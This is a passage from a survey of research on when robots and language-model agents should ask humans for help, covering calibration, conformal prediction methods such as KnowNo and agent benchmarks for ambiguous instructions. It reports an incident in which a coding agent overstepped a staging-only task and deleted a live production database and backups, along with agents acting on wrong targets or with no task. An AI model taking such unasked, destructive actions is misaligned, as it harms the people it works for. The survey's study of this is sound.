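Even a robot that is certain to fail shouldn't ask for help if the human can't improve the outcome. The first section compared the learner's chance of being right now with its chance after hearing the answer, and risk covers only the first of these. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) added the second for a robot that explores unknown ground. A network uses the robot's recent movements and a map of its surroundings to predict both how well the robot would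 do alone and how much progress would follow an intervention. They trained it on 134 recorded missions in simulation, rewarding progress and requests that led to useful help, and penalizing unnecessary requests. The resulting policy asked most often when it predicted little progress alone and a lot with help.

Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a four-legged robot outdoors while checking its labels for objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions, one without alerts, one with the learned alerts, and one with alerts from a fixed rule. The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

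The learned gate sent an average of 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17.0 for the stall rule, and a larger share of them led to useful interventions (63% against 47%). The robot explored 678 square meters with the learned gate, compared with 596 under the stall rule and 569 without alerts. Participants rated their workload lowest with the learned gate, but they did not find its alerts significantly more useful than the stall rule's or trust the robot significantly more. The researchers suggest that a fixed rule may be easier to trust because it responds to things people can see, such as a robot that has stopped.

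## Calibrating the learner's uncertainty

Most robot gates compare a score with a threshold. A good score ranks dangerous states above safe ones, but the ranking doesn't determine where to set the threshold. An ensemble variance of 0.01, for instance, isn't a probability. The ask-or-act rule requires a probability that matches how often the learner is right.

### Calibration and ranking

A learner's confidence is calibrated if, among all its predictions with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a learner can be calibrated without distinguishing its doubtful predictions from its reliable ones. For example, a learner that is right 75% of the time overall is calibrated if it reports 0.75 every time. Giving higher confidence to correct predictions than to wrong ones is a separate ability, called ranking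 or discrimination.

Suppose a robot faces 50 easy tasks, where its best guess is right 45 times, and 50 hard ones, where it is right 30 times. The penalty is again 10 for a mistake and 2 for a question, so the robot should ask when its confidence is below 0.8. The human always answers correctly. The table compares three ways the robot could report its confidence.

| Reported confidence | Calibration error | Ranking (AUROC) | Brier score | When the robot asks | Average loss per task |
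|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 on every task | 0 | 0.50 | 0.188 | Always | 2.0 |
| 0.99 on easy tasks, 0.95 on hard ones | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.230 | Never | 2.5 |
| 0.90 on easy tasks, 0.60 on hard ones | 0 | 0.70 | 0.165 | On hard tasks | 1.5 |

The calibration error here is the expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its share of correct predictions, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. In the second row the gaps are 0.09 and 0.35, so the ECE is 0.22. AUROC measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right guess has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is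 better, and a learner needs both good calibration and good ranking to do well on it.

The robots in the second and third rows rank the tasks in the same order, but one never asks and the other asks exactly when it should. Lowering 0.99 to 0.90 and 0.95 to 0.60 would fix the overconfident robot. Temperature scaling is a common way to make this kind of correction. It divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that the best constant for GPT-4o on a set of factual questions was 4.1, so its unscaled probabilities were far too extreme. After scaling, the ECE was 0.046 and the AUROC was 0.90.

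Lin and colleagues note that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the number of bins and where their boundaries lie, and that these choices can change which method looks best. Calculating it also requires knowing whether each prediction was right, which is often unclear halfway through a task.

### A threshold from past errors

Better probabilities still don't promise that a robot using them will fail only so often. Conformal prediction offers a promise of this kind, and it works even with badly calibrated probabilities. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. One of their examples is "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

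1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labeled A to D. The system adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the system records the probability of each letter.
3. The system drops every option whose probability is below a cutoff.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the human to choose.

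The cutoff comes from past cases in which someone has marked the right option. Each case gets an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. Suppose there are 19 cases and the user permits an error rate of 20%. The system takes the 16th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 16. If that score is 0.7, the system keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3.

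Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.06 to the options in a new case. Two options pass the cutoff, so the robot asks the human. If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, only one passes and the robot acts.

This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its error score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has a 16 in 20, or 80%, chance of being no higher than the 16th smallest old score, in which case the right option passes the cutoff. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

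The 80% is an average over all the sets of 19 cases the user might have collected. For any one set, the true rate typically differs from 80% by about 9 percentage points. With 400 cases, the typical difference is about 2 points. Ren and colleagues used 400 and made the cutoff slightly stricter, so that 99% of such sets would meet the target. Labeling 400 cases took them about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

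### How KnowNo performed

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. One worked in an office kitchen, where it had to pick up objects, put them away or throw them out. The other sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, which the instructions only partly revealed. The researchers compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a threshold. They tuned the threshold so that Simple Set would choose the right plan as often as KnowNo.

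| | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | matched to KnowNo | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asking | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, Simple Set | matched to KnowNo | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |

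KnowNo reached its target for choosing a plan and asked for help less than Simple Set did. In the sorting task, the robot still needed help at least once in 92% of trials. The researchers had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so these rates don't show how often KnowNo would ask in an ordinary kitchen.

In simulation, with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo stayed closer to the target than the other methods across three kinds of ambiguity. One alternative had the language model state whether it was certain. This did well at some success rates, but the user couldn't choose the rate.

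A weak model can also meet the target if the robot asks for help more often. If a model always gives all five options a probability of 0.2, all 19 past error scores are 0.8 and the cutoff is 0.2. All five options then survive every time, so the robot always asks, and it always chooses the right plan if the human always answers correctly. The same thing happened to a lesser degree with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen tasks, which Ren and colleagues ran with that model on paper only. GPT-3.5 was biased toward options D and E, but the system still chose the right plan 87% of the time because it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the main model. A system's success rate is therefore weak evidence of the quality of its confidence unless one also knows how often it asked.

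### Where the guarantee stops

In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, below the 85% target. Ren and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses and that the human answers correctly. If the robot asks in 67% of cases and the human answers a tenth of the questions wrongly, the success rate can fall by up to 7 percentage points.

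Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee is only an average over cases like the calibration cases. Suppose four in five requests are for drinks and the rest are for medicine. If the right option passes the cutoff for 95% of drink requests but only 20% of medicine requests, the average is 80%. The system then meets its 80% target even though it excludes the right option for most medicine requests.

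The counting argument also fails if the new case doesn't come from the same source as the old ones. A cutoff calibrated in an office kitchen is not guaranteed to work in a home with unfamiliar appliances, and KnowNo would not detect the problem.

A correct option may also be missing from the list. If option E passes the cutoff, the human can supply the missing action. But if the model gives E a low probability and the only remaining option is wrong, the robot acts on it. The guarantee also assumes that the model's text input describes every relevant object. If the camera misses the metal bowl, nothing in that input shows that the instruction is ambiguous.

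### From single steps to whole tasks

A robot that makes many decisions needs more than calibration at each one. If it keeps the right option among its candidates at 95% of steps, and the steps are independent, it does so throughout a ten-step task only about 60% of the time. The steps usually aren't independent, so this calculation is unreliable. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent whose two steps both depend on one coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent correctly reports 0.5 for each. Multiplying these gives a 0.25 chance that both succeed, but the actual chance is 0.5 if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

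KnowNo treats the whole sequence of steps as one case, so it doesn't need to multiply per-step probabilities. Each sequence's error score is 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step. A cutoff set from these scores then keeps the right option at every step of a new task with the chosen probability.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate on whether the task succeeds, which accounts for errors in carrying out an action as well as in choosing it. Their robot policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, using stored demonstrations from similar situations. Like SafeDAgger, it asks for help when it predicts a large discrepancy. A predicted discrepancy has no fixed relation to success, so they test a range of thresholds on held-out tasks, with the expert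 helping whenever the robot asks, and count the failures. They discard any threshold whose failure rate could plausibly exceed the user's limit, then choose the remaining threshold that leads to the fewest requests.

Suppose the user permits 20% failures, and there are ten candidate thresholds with 100 test tasks each. To keep the overall chance of approving a bad threshold below 10%, each threshold has to pass a test at the 1% level, which means the robot can fail at most 10 of the 100 tasks. The robot must therefore succeed on at least 90% of test tasks to support a guarantee of 80% success, and the testing takes 1,000 runs with an expert on call. Testing only a few thresholds and inferring the rest isn't safe, because each request changes the states the robot reaches afterwards, and raising the threshold can even make it ask more.

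Across three policies and four sets of benchmark tasks, this method raised the average success rate by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points compared with the same kind of policy that did not ask for help. It met the target in most settings.

Another approach lets the robot recognize when it can't do the task. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) have a robot policy generate several possible movements. One network predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model reads descriptions of these outcomes and picks the one that fits the instruction, or "none of the above". Conformal prediction then reduces the list, much as in KnowNo. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question, such as whether the person wanted the block on the left or the right. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests an intervention and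 later trains on it. In ambiguous situations, the method did 30% better than earlier ones that used the vision-language model's choice without calibration.

*INSIGHT* (2025) considers conformal prediction a useful diagnostic baseline but recommends methods designed for robots that act over many steps. It describes networks that learn to recognize when a robot needs help from how its uncertainty changes over time. These networks were most reliable when people had labeled the training data in detail.

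### When the human changes strategy

A cutoff set from old cases goes out of date if the human starts doing the task differently. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, keep adjusting it while the robot works. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each of the robot's actions that is meant to contain the expert's action a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. When the interval gets too wide, the robot asks for help.

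The difficulty is that the robot sees the expert's action only when the expert is helping. ConformalDAgger updates the width q of the interval with the rule

q_new = q + (γ/p)(miss − α) if the expert's action is known, and q_new = q if it isn't.

Here, miss is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the permitted share of misses, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of getting feedback at that moment, not the learner's confidence. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and constant feedback, a miss widens the interval by 0.009 and a hit narrows it by 0.001. These changes cancel out at nine hits per miss. If feedback arrives only a fifth of the time, the steps are five times as large, 0.045 and 0.005, to compensate for the updates the robot couldn't make.

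In the long run, the share of misses approaches α even if the expert changes strategy, because the proof makes no assumption about where the cases come from. But with the numbers above and errors on a scale from 0 to 1, Zhao and colleagues' bound on the difference from α is about 105/T after T steps. It guarantees nothing for a task of 100 steps, and it guarantees a share within 10 percentage points of α only after about 1,050 steps. ConformalDAgger also resets the interval at the start of each attempt. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot tasks are finite and rely on experiments to show that the method is useful.

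In simulation, a robot learned to move a cup to a goal, and the expert switched to a different goal in the fifth round. Before the switch, the expert intervened about 20% of the time. In the fifth round, the rate rose to about 60% with ConformalDAgger and about 30% with EnsembleDAgger, and the robot learned the new goal faster with ConformalDAgger. LazyDAgger needed more interventions than ConformalDAgger. When the expert's goal stayed the same, the methods performed similarly.

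The researchers then taught a real robot arm to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard. A person gave 50 demonstrations with straight strokes, then switched to a zigzag while supervising the robot. After the switch, requests for help rose sharply with ConformalDAgger, to about 35 time steps of help in total, but only slightly with EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger. LazyDAgger requested help at similar moments to ConformalDAgger but not in every attempt, so it collected too little data on the new strategy. After retraining, the robot made a more distinct zigzag with ConformalDAgger than with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger.

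Zhao and colleagues suspect that the older gates failed to detect the change because the demonstrations varied little while the sponge was touching the board. The robot's predictions agreed with each other there, and they still agreed after the human changed strategy. A score based only on the old demonstrations could not have detected the new strategy. The "ensemble" in this test was three samples from one diffusion policy, and the researchers judged the zigzags by eye.

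ConformalDAgger also depends on feedback that the robot didn't request. When the interval is narrow, the robot doesn't ask, and unless someone steps in, it never receives an action that would widen the interval. In the experiments, the human gave unrequested feedback with a probability of 20% at any time. On the real robot, the interface prompted the person for this feedback at random. Without these prompts, a robot could keep wiping in straight lines indefinitely if the person wasn't watching.

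### When two actions are too close to separate

The methods so far find a threshold for a learner's score. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) instead derives a rule for when to ask from the answers the learner has already received. In selective sampling, cases arrive one at a time and the learner decides whether to request a label for each. The expert is noisy and sometimes recommends the wrong action. The learner's goal is to match the policy that always takes the expert's most likely recommendation.

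In the current state, the learner estimates the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the expert's two most likely recommendations. It works out how far off that estimate could be by considering every model that fits the earlier answers reasonably well. It asks only if an error that large could change which action the expert is most likely to recommend.

Suppose the learner estimates that the expert would recommend braking 60% of the time and accelerating 40%, a margin of 0.2. If that margin could be off by 0.3, the true margin is between −0.1 and 0.5, so accelerating might be the better action and the learner asks. After further answers reduce the possible error to 0.1, the true margin is at least 0.1, so braking is the better action and the learner stops asking. The expert's recommendations are as random as before, but the rule avoids using questions on randomness that answers can't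 remove.

For T attempts at a task of H steps, Sekhari and colleagues prove these bounds, which hold with high probability:

regret ≤ H Σ_h T_ε,h + (H/ε²) Σ_h R_h

queries ≤ H Σ_h T_ε,h + (H/ε²) Σ_h R_h E_h

The formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and each bound uses the value of ε that makes it smallest. Regret is the total reward that the learner loses compared with the policy it is meant to match. T_ε,h is the number of attempts in which that policy, at step h, reaches a state with a margin of ε or less. R_h measures the error that the learner's prediction method accumulates, and for a finite set of N candidate models it grows only with the logarithm of N. E_h, the eluder dimension, is roughly the number of states where a model that fits all the earlier answers can still be wrong. For linear models, it is about the number of parameters.

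If the margin is always above some ε, the first term disappears. Neither the regret nor the number of queries then grows with the number of attempts, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving ε makes both bounds four times as large. The eluder dimension appears only in the bound on queries, so a very flexible set of models makes the learner ask more without making its decisions worse. Sekhari and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

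The bounds assume that one of the learner's candidate models describes the expert correctly and that the expert's noise follows a known form. The margin needs to be large only in states that the target policy would visit. This matters because a human driver may be sure what to do in normal traffic but unsure in the strange situations a learner gets into.

Having a noisy expert also affects the dispute about whether interaction is worthwhile. Foster and colleagues' favorable results for cloning were for a deterministic expert. Sekhari and colleagues show that when the expert is noisy, there are tasks of H steps on which any learner restricted to recorded demonstrations needs a number of them proportional to 2^H. For 20 steps, 2^H is about a million.

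In an experiment on balancing a pole on a moving cart, their method performed as well as learners that asked at every step, while asking far less often. But with a large neural network, it is hard to account exactly for every model that fits the earlier answers. Like the doubt rule, this rule makes the learner ask needlessly when several actions are right. If the expert takes two good routes equally often, the margin is zero and the learner never stops asking.

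### The confidence of language models

A language model can express confidence through the probabilities it gives to possible answers or through a number it states when prompted. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use such signals when deciding not to answer. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. When they added a fifth option to decline, it chose that option for 56.6% of the questions. Its calibrated confidence from the first round predicted these choices far better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

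To test for a causal link, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, to resemble its activity at higher or lower confidence. It declined 66.5% of questions at the low-confidence extreme and 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. In another test, the fifth option was to seek advice from a better-informed model, and the prompt set the confidence below which to choose it. The models responded to the threshold, but Gemma did so only after the researchers reworded the prompt. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma sought advice less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%.

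GPT-4o made poor use of its confidence signal when choosing which questions to decline. It declined more than half of them, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its calibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so a strict cutoff on that confidence would probably have left a much more accurate set of answers.

Confidence is less reliable in longer tasks. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested five models on online shopping, household chores in a text-based simulation, and tasks on copies of real websites, asking them to state their confidence at each step. GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, was overconfident on every benchmark with every prompt. Its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

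GPT-5.1's confidence sometimes ranked successes above failures very well, but only because failed attempts ran longer. Combining its confidence across all the steps of a household task separated successes from failures with an AUROC of at least 0.90, while the number of steps alone gave 0.96 to 0.99. Lin and colleagues similarly found that, in tasks of up to 50 steps, four models' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number did. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only late.

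Matsnev proposes having the model report both its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request, from 0 if the request is complete to 1 if critical details are missing. The agent asks for clarification when its uncertainty about the request reaches a threshold, normally 0.5. On the household tasks, half of which lacked a detail, F1, the standard measure of the balance between catching incomplete requests and not asking about complete ones, was 73% higher on average than with a single confidence score. The extra instructions seem to have interfered slightly with the tasks, since average task success across all the benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%.

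No uncertainty threshold suited every model. On the household tasks, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 asked about from 48% to 4%. The same change helped DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, which still asked about nearly all the incomplete requests and asked about fewer complete ones. A stated uncertainty of 0.6 evidently means different things in different models, so a developer has to set the threshold separately for each.

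Conformal prediction can use past conversations to calibrate when a chatbot should stop asking for clarification. In *Conf-Gen* (2026), a language model rates how ambiguous a user's question is, and the chatbot keeps asking for clarification until the rating falls below a cutoff. The method sets the cutoff so that, with a chosen probability, the question is unambiguous by the time the chatbot answers. A higher probability requires more clarification. As with KnowNo, the guarantee only limits how often the chatbot asks too little, so a chatbot with a poor rating model could meet it by asking too much.

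A learner can also become more confident after an answer without becoming more accurate. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) tested models on games in which they had to work out which item a description referred to. Their confidence was high throughout and only slightly lower when they asked for clarification. Only 42% of Qwen-72B's questions were relevant to the task. When people answered its questions, its confidence rose but its accuracy fell slightly in most conditions. An agent that stops asking once its confidence passes a threshold could therefore stop after an answer that hasn't helped.

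## Whether language-model agents ask about ambiguous instructions

A model's uncertainty about a request is useful only if the model acts on it. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by running commands or searching the web. The harness is the program that gives the model its tools, carries out its commands and passes its questions to the user. To handle an underspecified instruction well, an agent has to notice that something is missing, decide to ask about it, ask the right question, and use the answer.

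Failures at the first two steps look alike from the outside, because in both cases the agent carries on without asking. But an agent that doesn't notice gaps has to get better at reading requests, while one that notices them and carries on anyway needs a better rule for when to ask.

### What a silent guess can cost

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, describe an incident, reported in 2026, at PocketOS, a company that provided software to car-rental businesses. A coding agent was working on a task meant for the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit. The agent acted on the live system and deleted the company's production database and its backups.

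Tools that need exact values create a similar problem. *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the request "Set an alarm to wake me up", which doesn't include a time. The alarm function can't run without one, so a model that doesn't ask has to make one up. If it picks 7:00 and the user has a 6:00 train, the user finds out too late to catch it.

Wang and colleagues had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 real web services. Of the faulty requests, 56.0% left out information the service needed. The researchers built a test called Noisy ToolBench around such faults and found that models tend to invent the missing values.

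Ji and colleagues measured how often agents guess wrong in software operations when they can run commands without confirmation. They wrote 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service, and varied how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it named the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They tested five combinations of model and harness. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or more than it should have. Of the runs with an action, 67.9% were safe and correct when the instruction named a unique target, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest.

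The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would hit a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). Under the ask-or-act rule, an agent should ask more when the possible loss is larger, and the people in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study tended to do so.

### Hiding the details of a software problem

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete test of all four steps. It starts from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (problem reports) from public Python projects. Each issue comes with tests that check whether a code change fixes it. Human reviewers had confirmed that the issues were detailed enough to solve.

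Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten every issue, keeping its technical terms but dropping much of the detail. The shortened versions contain fewer code snippets and error messages than vague issues written by real users, so they are a fairly harsh test. Each agent then worked under three conditions:

- **Full.** The agent gets the original issue and can't ask questions.
- **Hidden.** The agent gets the shortened issue and can't ask questions.
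- **Interaction.** The agent gets the shortened issue and can question a simulated user. This user is another copy of GPT-4o, which has the original issue and the locations of the files that need changing. If the answer isn't there, it replies that it doesn't have the information.

In the main experiment, the prompt for the third condition required the agent to ask questions. Without that requirement, the models rarely asked any. The experiment therefore measures how much questions help when an agent asks them.

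The questions helped all six models. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 59%, and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. The largest improvement over the hidden condition was 74%. The shares of the full-information score don't measure how much of the lost performance the questions recovered. If an agent solves 50% of issues with full information, 25% with the shortened version and 40% after asking, it reaches 80% of its full-information score but recovers only 60% of what it lost.

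A separate experiment tested whether the models could tell when to ask. Each agent received either the original or the shortened issue at random, and asking was optional. The researchers tried three prompts and counted only questions in the first three turns. The first number in each table cell is the share of shortened issues where the agent failed to ask, and the second is the share of original issues where it asked needlessly.

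| Model | Told it may ask if anything is unclear | Told to check that nothing is missing | Told that asking is critical to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
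| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Only the two Claude Sonnet models distinguished shortened issues from complete ones well, and each needed a particular prompt to do it. Llama 3.1 asked more often when the prompt encouraged it, but it asked about complete issues as often as shortened ones. Deepseek-v2 asked less often the more the prompt encouraged asking.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues interpret the results as a failure to detect missing information. But the experiment recorded only whether a model asked, so it can't distinguish a model that didn't detect the gap from one that detected it and went ahead anyway. This distinction matters for Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked when asking was optional. When the prompt required questions, it asked about six per issue and got more information from them than any other model.

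### Recognizing ambiguity and answering anyway

To separate noticing an ambiguity from deciding what to do about it, researchers have to test both on the same questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026), Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One of their examples is "Who played Annie?", since different actresses played the role in 1982, 1999 and 2014. Each model had to answer every question in one task and say whether it was ambiguous in another.

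Most of the models correctly labeled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. But when the task was to answer the questions, they almost always did so without asking for clarification. Models in the Claude 3.5 family asked most often, and they included a clarifying question in only about 5% of their responses to ambiguous questions.

The gap is large, but it overstates how well the models could recognize ambiguity, because most of them also labeled many clear questions as ambiguous. Suppose a model labels 70% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also 50% of the clear ones. It can tell them apart, but much less well than the 70% alone suggests. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and recognized at most 27% of the ambiguous questions.

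In the answering task, the instruction to answer may also have discouraged questions. A wrong guess about a musical does little harm, so the ask-or-act rule would often favor guessing. Still, if a model had asked about every question it would have called ambiguous, it would have asked far more often than any of these models did.

Su and Cardie then repeated both tasks with relevant Wikipedia passages attached to each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but they also made the models even less likely to ask. They did not help the models recognize ambiguous questions, although a passage about three versions of *Annie* ought to make the ambiguity easier to see. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat a supporting passage mainly as a sign that the question has an answer.

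The models in this study, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by 2026, but a newer model showed the same split between noticing and asking in a more extreme test. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (June 2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues took agents partway through a task and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agents could still see what they had done so far and what they could do next, and the prompt explicitly allowed them to ask. Asking was the only sensible choice because they had no goal to work toward.

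When the task was missing, GPT-5.6-Sol still took an action in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 94.6% in an online shop and 36.7% in a set of science experiments. In some responses, the tested models stated that the task was missing and then acted anyway.

Whether the agent acted depended heavily on what it had just done. In the household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the situation suggested an obvious next step, such as opening a cabinet after carrying an object to it, but in only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. Like Su and Cardie's Wikipedia passages, an obvious next step makes it easier to continue but doesn't clarify what the user wants.

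### Asking the right question

When agents do ask, their questions are often good. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built DiscoBench, a set of 211 mostly Chinese web-research problems with ambiguities planted along the way. For instance, an agent might have to identify a film from a description that fits two films. In the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.7 had an F1 score of 48.9% for detecting the ambiguities, but 92.0% of its questions were accurate. Qwen3.6-Max had a detection score of 16.0% and a question accuracy of 94.7%, and it asked about one question for every 14 problems.

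The agents often kept searching instead of asking, and Tao and colleagues found that this tended to produce worse results than guessing right away. More searching can't reveal which of two films the user had in mind, but the agents treated the missing detail as a fact they could look up.

Coding agents have more trouble with some kinds of ambiguity than others. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) made each of 750 programming problems unclear in three ways, by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement, or replacing a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". When GPT-4o couldn't ask questions, it solved 89.02% of the clear problems but only 10.37% of those with a missing requirement, 9.76% of those with a missing goal and 6.71% of those with a vague term. Vague terms were also the hardest for most of the eleven agents tested with questions allowed, perhaps because an instruction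 like "clean up" looks complete, while a missing goal or requirement is easier to notice.

The prompt encouraged all eleven agents to ask questions, so their scores reflect skill at asking more than willingness to ask. Over several turns, GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing requirements, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3% and took about 60% more turns. GPT5-Coder tended to put all its questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder often asked about one detail and identified the next one it needed only after getting a reply.

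*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests only whether a model can choose the right question to ask. Each problem lacks exactly one fact, and the model is given a list of questions and must pick the one that would supply it. The leading models of early 2025 did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Models that could solve the complete version of a problem could not always identify what was missing from the incomplete one.

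An agent also has to avoid questions that it could answer itself or that the user can't answer. In *Ambig-SWE*, the two Claude Sonnet models looked through the code before asking roughly four questions, mostly about how the program should behave. Deepseek-v2 asked right away, often about details of the code that a user wouldn't know. Llama 3.1 asked fewer than three questions on average, and they were too general to yield much information.

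### Using the answer

An agent can get useful answers from the user and still fail the task. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 got almost the same amount of information from the simulated user, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. Much of this difference probably comes from programming ability, since Haiku is the weaker coder and both models reached a similar share of their scores on fully specified issues.

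Qwen 3 Coder seems to have had a different problem, which was failing to use the file locations it was given. It solved 52.4% of the issues where the user had told it which files to change, and 55.4% of the others. The comparison isn't controlled, because the model chose when to ask for file locations. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues read through its work and saw it receive a file's location, then search the code until it found the same file.

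DiscoBench suggests a similar limit for a stronger model. When the prompt warned Claude Opus 4.7 that requests might be ambiguous, it asked nearly twice as many questions and its detection score rose from 48.9% to 68.9%, but its share of correct final answers changed little, from 39.8% to 38.9%. Across the ten models with results for both prompts, the average share of correct answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

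Sometimes the answer itself is vague, and the agent has to ask again. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ClarifyMT-Bench* with ten models and 6,120 short conversations. The simulated users had six styles of reply, including precise, vague, contradictory and off-topic. At every turn, the model chose whether to ask or answer. The models' average share of correct choices fell from 77% at the first turn to 54% at the second and 49% at the third. Every model did worse at the third turn than at the first, and Qwen-2.5-7B dropped the most, from 87.4% to 20.9%.

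Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too soon as a conversation goes on, but some waited too long to answer cooperative users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly only 36.8% of the time when the user's replies were precise.

### Agents tested in late 2026

Two studies from October 2026 cover more recent agents, though not the strongest models of that time. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models (GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.6-Luna, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4) in each of four harnesses on 48 practical computer tasks. Each task had a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the rules (such as which files were off limits) were either ambiguous or missing. To succeed, an agent had to finish the task and follow the rules of the complete version, including any left out of the instruction it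 received.

| What was wrong with the instruction | Task finished | Rules kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

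The zero in the last row is weak evidence about the agents' judgment, because nobody had told them the rule they broke. Comparing the goal and rules rows is more informative. Agents mostly got stuck without a clear goal, but they finished as many tasks as before when only the rules were unclear, and the user would not be able to tell from the result that anything had gone wrong.

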